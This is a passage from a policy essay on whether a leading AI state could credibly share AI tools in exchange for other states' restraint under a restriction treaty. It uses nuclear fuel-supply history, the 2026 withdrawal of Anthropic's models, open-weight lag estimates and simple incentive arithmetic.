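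The objection that sharing narrow tools would add dangerous capability is strongest when the recipient is a close rival, because a close rival would most want help with hacking, planning, chips and AI research. The leading state could not share tools for any of these without arming its competitor or helping it in the AI race.

The leader may be able to avoid part of the problem by sharing what a dangerous tool produces rather than the tool itself. Anthropic's papers gave every government, including rival ones, better information about which ciphers to rely on, and none needed access to the models. A leader could similarly search a recipient's software for flaws and send back repairs, but the recipient would have to let a foreign power examine its systems and trust it to report everything it found. Others can check a proof that an attack works but not a laboratory's claim that it looked for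 attacks and found none, which is partly why the Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

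## Whether supply can be trusted, and what rival suppliers do to the bargain

A lagging state that gives up its own AI programme in return for a foreign tool has to believe that the tool will remain available. The arrangements that are safest for the leader, such as remote use, are also the easiest for it to end, and it may do so for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The leader, in turn, has to worry about rival suppliers, because a recipient that can get something nearly as good elsewhere without conditions has little reason to keep the leader's conditions.

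### Fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

The American company GE built two power reactors at Tarapur in western India, which began operating in 1969 on imported enriched uranium. The United States had guaranteed the fuel supply in a 1963 agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* calls this guarantee anomalous because other American nuclear agreements reportedly contained nothing like it.

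The United States stopped honoring the promise after American law changed. In 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, Congress made major nuclear exports to countries such as India conditional on inspection of all their nuclear sites. India refused on grounds of sovereignty. Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, describes how President Carter repeatedly overrode congressional opposition to continue the fuel shipments, while American officials looked for a replacement supplier other than the Soviet Union. By late 1979 they had settled on France. American deliveries ended in 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*.

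India could fairly complain that the United States had added a condition fifteen years after signing, and Washington could reply that India's test had changed the situation. A state that accepts AI tools should expect similar disputes, because the supplier's legislature may later change the terms for reasons it considers good.

The cut-off achieved little as a means of pressure. India had to keep changing suppliers, but it never accepted the condition. Nuclear Engineering International reports that France and China supplied fuel for the reactors in the 1980s and 1990s. When France's arrangement was about to expire, France hinted that it might keep supplying fuel if India joined the NPT, according to the India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*. India did not join. Russia shipped fuel in 2001 over the objections of most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, claiming an exception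 for safety. It stopped in 2004 under pressure from the group, then resumed in 2006.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A supplier can cut off access to an online AI model immediately, whereas a reactor can run for a while on the fuel it already has. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to end all use of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

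The government gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the danger. But whether the danger was serious or minor, the problem was in the model's safeguards, so a foreign government could not have kept its access by behaving better.

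By 27 June the government had partly lifted the controls and was deciding which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Foreign customers went without the models for up to 19 days.

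At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It then received clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. The government completed a framework for such releases in August but had not published it by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A leading state that wanted to promise AI tools under a treaty would have to settle that question first.

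Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Other European politicians called for Europe to speed up work on its own models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies. That may be right about the motive, but a hospital that relies on a model needs to know how often it will lose access, whatever the reason.

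The practical harm seems to have been small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model of comparable ability, remained available, as did open-weight models a few months behind. European governments also had not yet built American models deeply into public services. A technology-sharing bargain would remove some of this protection, because the recipient would depend on the leader's tools.

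### What doubtful supply costs the treaty

Let V be the yearly value of a tool to a member state, and W the value of the best substitute it could get without accepting the treaty. Let p be the chance that the supplier cuts off a state that has complied, and q the chance that it cuts off one that is cheating. The expected yearly loss from cheating is

(q − p) × (V − W)

A state that expects to lose the tool whether or not it complies has no reason to comply in order to keep it. Suppose the tool is worth 100, there is no substitute, and a cheater has an 80% chance of losing access. If a compliant state has a 5% chance of losing access, cheating reduces the tool's expected value to the state by 75. If that chance is 40%, cheating reduces it by only 40. The gain from joining also falls, from 95 to 60. This gain is (1 − p) × (V − W), where p is a compliant state's chance of losing access, V is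 the tool's value and W is the substitute's value.

It also has a reason to build its own AI as insurance. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concluded from the June episode that France and Europe must develop their own frontier research and enough computing power to support it. Nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed a law meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. This is a sensible precaution for Europe today, but under a restriction treaty, a state that built large clusters in case its supplier failed would also have much of what a defector needs. Unreliable supply can therefore raise both the number of defectors (d1) and their chance of success (s1) in the test set out earlier.

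### Remedies for unreliable supply

A good remedy would protect compliant states but not cheaters. Having several suppliers protects both to some extent. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of cutting off a compliant state and an 80% chance of cutting off a cheater, and any one supplier can meet all of a state's needs.

| Number of suppliers | Compliant state loses all supply | Cheater loses all supply | Difference |
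|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| 2 | 1% | 64% | 63 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 51% | 51 points |

A second supplier makes the promise of supply much more reliable, but a third helps a cheat considerably while adding little for an honest state. If two suppliers agreed to act together against cheats but separately otherwise, the difference would rise to 79 points. The United States wanted a similar arrangement for India. A 2008 law made it US policy to try to prevent other countries from replacing American nuclear exports to India if the United States stopped them.

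Stockpiles involve the same trade-off. India agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors partly on the understanding that it could build up enough fuel to last through any interruption. Congress wanted the reserve kept to "reasonable reactor operating requirements", apparently so that India would still fear the consequences of testing another bomb. Such a limit works for uranium because reactors use it up, but a state given a copy of an AI tool to cover a three-month interruption could use it for thirty years. The supplier could instead leave an older version in a sealed machine, if the seal could be trusted. This would not help with services such as storm forecasts, which cannot be produced months ahead and stored.

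An international operator could run the tool for everyone, but its location would not protect it from the supplier's government. The French council warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off, though it might help in negotiations. An international agency that used Fable 5 over the internet would have lost it on 12 June along with everyone else. To avoid that, it would need its own copy of the weights and a legal right to keep running them. The leader would then have to rely on the agency to punish cheats, which could be slow. The IAEA took 17 months to restrict Iran's aid projects after its Board found a breach.

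Escrow is a compromise in which the leader would deposit an encrypted copy of the tool with a neutral party. If the leader suspended supply without a finding that members had broken the treaty, the neutral party would start running the tool for them. The neutral party should let members use the tool but never release the weights. The leader would also have to keep the copy up to date, since it might otherwise be of little use within a year or two.

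The hardest case for escrow, which arose in June, is a government withdrawing a tool because it has discovered a real danger. Automatic release would put the dangerous tool back into use. A treaty could instead require the neutral party to switch members to the previous version while experts examined the problem. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the June withdrawal, which suggests this would be practical for tools whose earlier versions are still useful.

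Some states could ask for compensation instead. Under the 2010 arrangement on reprocessing American nuclear fuel in India, the two governments will discuss compensation if the United States suspends its consent for more than six months. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objects that this obliges Washington only to talk, whereas the American arrangements with Japan provide for an arbitral tribunal. A leading state could make its promise more credible by paying money into a fund in advance and letting a tribunal decide when to pay it out.

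Recipients with something the leader needs have a better remedy, because they can make a cut-off hurt the leader too. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe host more of the computing capacity that American companies are short of, and notes that Anthropic agreed in May to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. Large data centres abroad would also give a restriction treaty's inspectors more sites to check. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have leverage as well, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. A poor coastal state that wants storm forecasts has no such leverage over its supplier.

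India also kept leverage by reserving the right to relax its own restraint. Its agreement with the IAEA says it may take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail. The head of India's atomic energy commission described these only as sovereign actions, without specifying them, although the IAEA's director general said that the agreement's specific rules on termination would override the phrase. Sharing knowledge with an AI laggard instead of paying it gives it similar leverage, since it could go back to racing. But a treaty that released a state from its limits whenever a supplier failed would risk catastrophe over a commercial dispute.

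After the trouble at Tarapur, Russia gave India a sovereign guarantee of fuel for the whole life of new reactors, according to Industrial Info Resources. Under a further agreement in 2009, Russia would keep supplying fuel even if the agreement itself ended. Such a promise makes a supplier more attractive, but the more absolute it is, the less the supplier can punish a recipient that cheats.

### What states can get without the treaty

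The leading AI states already share technology without asking recipients to limit their own development. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, brings together countries that contribute capital, minerals, engineering or manufacturing to the AI supply chain. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an article by the China analyst Ryan Fedasiuk in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, reports that 15 countries had signed the alliance's declaration by June. India joined in February, which was a success for Washington. Nolan describes the scheme as explicitly aimed at countering Chinese AI development. Members are expected to align with the United States but not to keep their AI below a capability threshold.

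Fedasiuk sees it as a strength that a country which builds on American chips, cloud services and models will face switching costs for decades. Under a restriction treaty, those costs would make the threat of a cut-off more serious, but they would also make governments more cautious about becoming dependent, especially after June. A leading state that has already given a country its technology in return for political alignment also has less left to offer that country in return for restraint.

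China offers other countries a lot without such an alliance, because its developers publish many of their best models. The export controls it drafted in October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt public technology, so other countries would still be able to get the published models. A foreign ministry that wanted an alternative to an American offer could download Kimi K3.1 Pro without promising Beijing anything.

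American restrictions make that alternative more attractive. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that they could help Chinese companies sell rival models abroad. In The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, the security expert Alex Stamos says many companies have already prepared to switch to Chinese open-weight models. An unexplained cut-off therefore makes a supplier look unreliable (p) and prompts customers to find and test substitutes, which raises W.

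### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index combining many tests, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

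Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that the best open model comes close to the leading closed one at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. The Economist puts Chinese models six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cyberattack and defence at six to seven months.

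These figures compare public models, and laboratories may have stronger private ones. But access to an ordinary general model still looks like a weak inducement. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the leader's public models would freeze perhaps three to six months ahead of what anyone could download. A state that refused to sign could keep the models it had downloaded. If these were worth 80% as much to it as the leader's model, the penalty for cheating in the earlier example would fall from 75 to 15.

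Open weights are a less complete substitute than the benchmarks imply, because a government still needs chips, electricity and engineers to run a large model. But some smaller models can run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use one, without a signal, to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. These farmers are probably better served by a modest tool that works offline than by remote use of a superhuman one.

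The comparisons also cover general models, not the superhuman narrow tools a leader might share. If a company keeps its best protein-design tool private, there may be no open model close to it. The leader's strongest offer would therefore be a narrow tool with no good open equivalent, though the tools developers keep private tend to be more dangerous.

### What falling prices do to an offer

Even a tool without an equivalent today may soon have one, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI keeps falling. Suppose a leader provides a service that would cost the recipient $100 million a year to replace, and that this cost halves every eight months, as the computing needed for training does according to the estimate CNAS cited. The service would be worth $12.5 million a year after two years and about $1.6 million after four. The recipient would still be giving up as much as before, or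 more, by keeping its promise of restraint.

The leader's costs would fall too, so it could easily keep its promise, but the promise would no longer matter. To avoid this, the leader could promise access that keeps pace with its own technology rather than a fixed product, for example a forecasting tool never more than six months behind its own best. That promise would hold its value as long as forecasting kept improving. The leader could also add things that get cheaper more slowly, such as weather stations or trained medical staff.

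The French council expects access to become more expensive in some ways. It notes that investors have heavily subsidised the use of advanced AI, and that this may change as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Frontier models might then become a scarce resource controlled by a few suppliers. The newest models could become more expensive even as last year's abilities become cheap. In that case, recipients would value access to the newest models most, but a restriction treaty would have stopped the leader from making new general models.

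A ban on research into cheaper training, like the one in MIRI's draft, would hold back defectors and also preserve the value of the leader's offer, if states outside the treaty did not continue the research.

### How nuclear exporters undercut one another

Nuclear suppliers have usually agreed on minimum conditions but not on stricter ones. Egypt, for example, got Russian help with its El Dabaa reactor without accepting the stricter Additional Protocol. It could not so easily have used competition among suppliers to avoid the NPT's ordinary inspections, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had made inspection of all a customer's nuclear material a shared condition of major sales.

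The United States caused the most serious breach in that common condition in 2008, when it persuaded the group to exempt India, which it wanted as a strategic partner. Several governments asked for an explicit statement that supplies would end if India tested another weapon, but the final text omitted it and left decisions about trade with India mostly to individual governments. Any collective decision to stop exports after a test would need consensus, so a single supplier could block it.

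Other exporters moved quickly. India signed nuclear agreements with France and Russia within three months, and later with Canada, South Korea and others. By 2012 France had delivered uranium and Russia was building two reactors, while American companies had not begun to trade, partly because they feared being held liable for accidents under Indian law. The United States had used its influence to relax a common rule, but its competitors made the first sales. An AI supplier that waived a treaty's conditions for a favoured partner might also lose the first sales to its rivals.

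In 2011 the suppliers restored one limit by agreeing that a country had to be an NPT member in good standing to receive enrichment or reprocessing technology, which excluded India. Governments that would compete to sell reactors still agreed to withhold the few technologies most directly useful for making a bomb.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could hold to common terms

Suppose the United States and China each earn 10 a year from AI exports, in money and influence, while both require customers to comply with the treaty. If one drops this condition, it earns 15 for a year, then 6 a year once the other does the same. With these invented numbers, a country does better to keep the condition if it values next year's earnings at more than about 56% of this year's. But customers who have built on one country's technology are slow to leave. If the country that dropped the condition first retains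 enough of them to earn 9 a year afterwards, the threshold rises to 83%. If it retains enough to earn 10, it does better to drop the condition however patient it is. The switching costs that Fedasiuk welcomes would therefore make it harder for the two suppliers to cooperate.

The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging. Washington and Moscow helped set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because both feared the spread of the bomb. But rivals can agree on that and still compete for customers. When supplying American fuel to Tarapur became politically difficult, Washington looked for another supplier that would both satisfy Congress and keep Moscow out.

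The United States and China have both begun to control their most capable AI models, but mainly to protect their own security and technology. Neither has made foreign sales depend on the buyer's restraint. In any such agreement, China would be both the laggard that the United States most wants to restrain and a supplier whose help the United States needs to restrain others. China could reasonably ask for major concessions in return for performing both roles.

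The two governments would also have to control what their companies publish. A shared condition on exports would have little effect if an American or Chinese developer could release a comparable model for anyone to download. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A complete ban may not be necessary, since most published models would not harm a restriction treaty. But the suppliers would have to agree on which tools to withhold before any developer released them.

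The United States and China would probably do best with a short list of conditions that concern only breaches of the treaty. If either added demands about trade or foreign policy, the other could win the customer by leaving them out. A short list would also ease the recipient's worry about losing supply. If the United States cut off a state over an unrelated quarrel, that state could turn to China, but both suppliers would cut off a state caught training a forbidden model.
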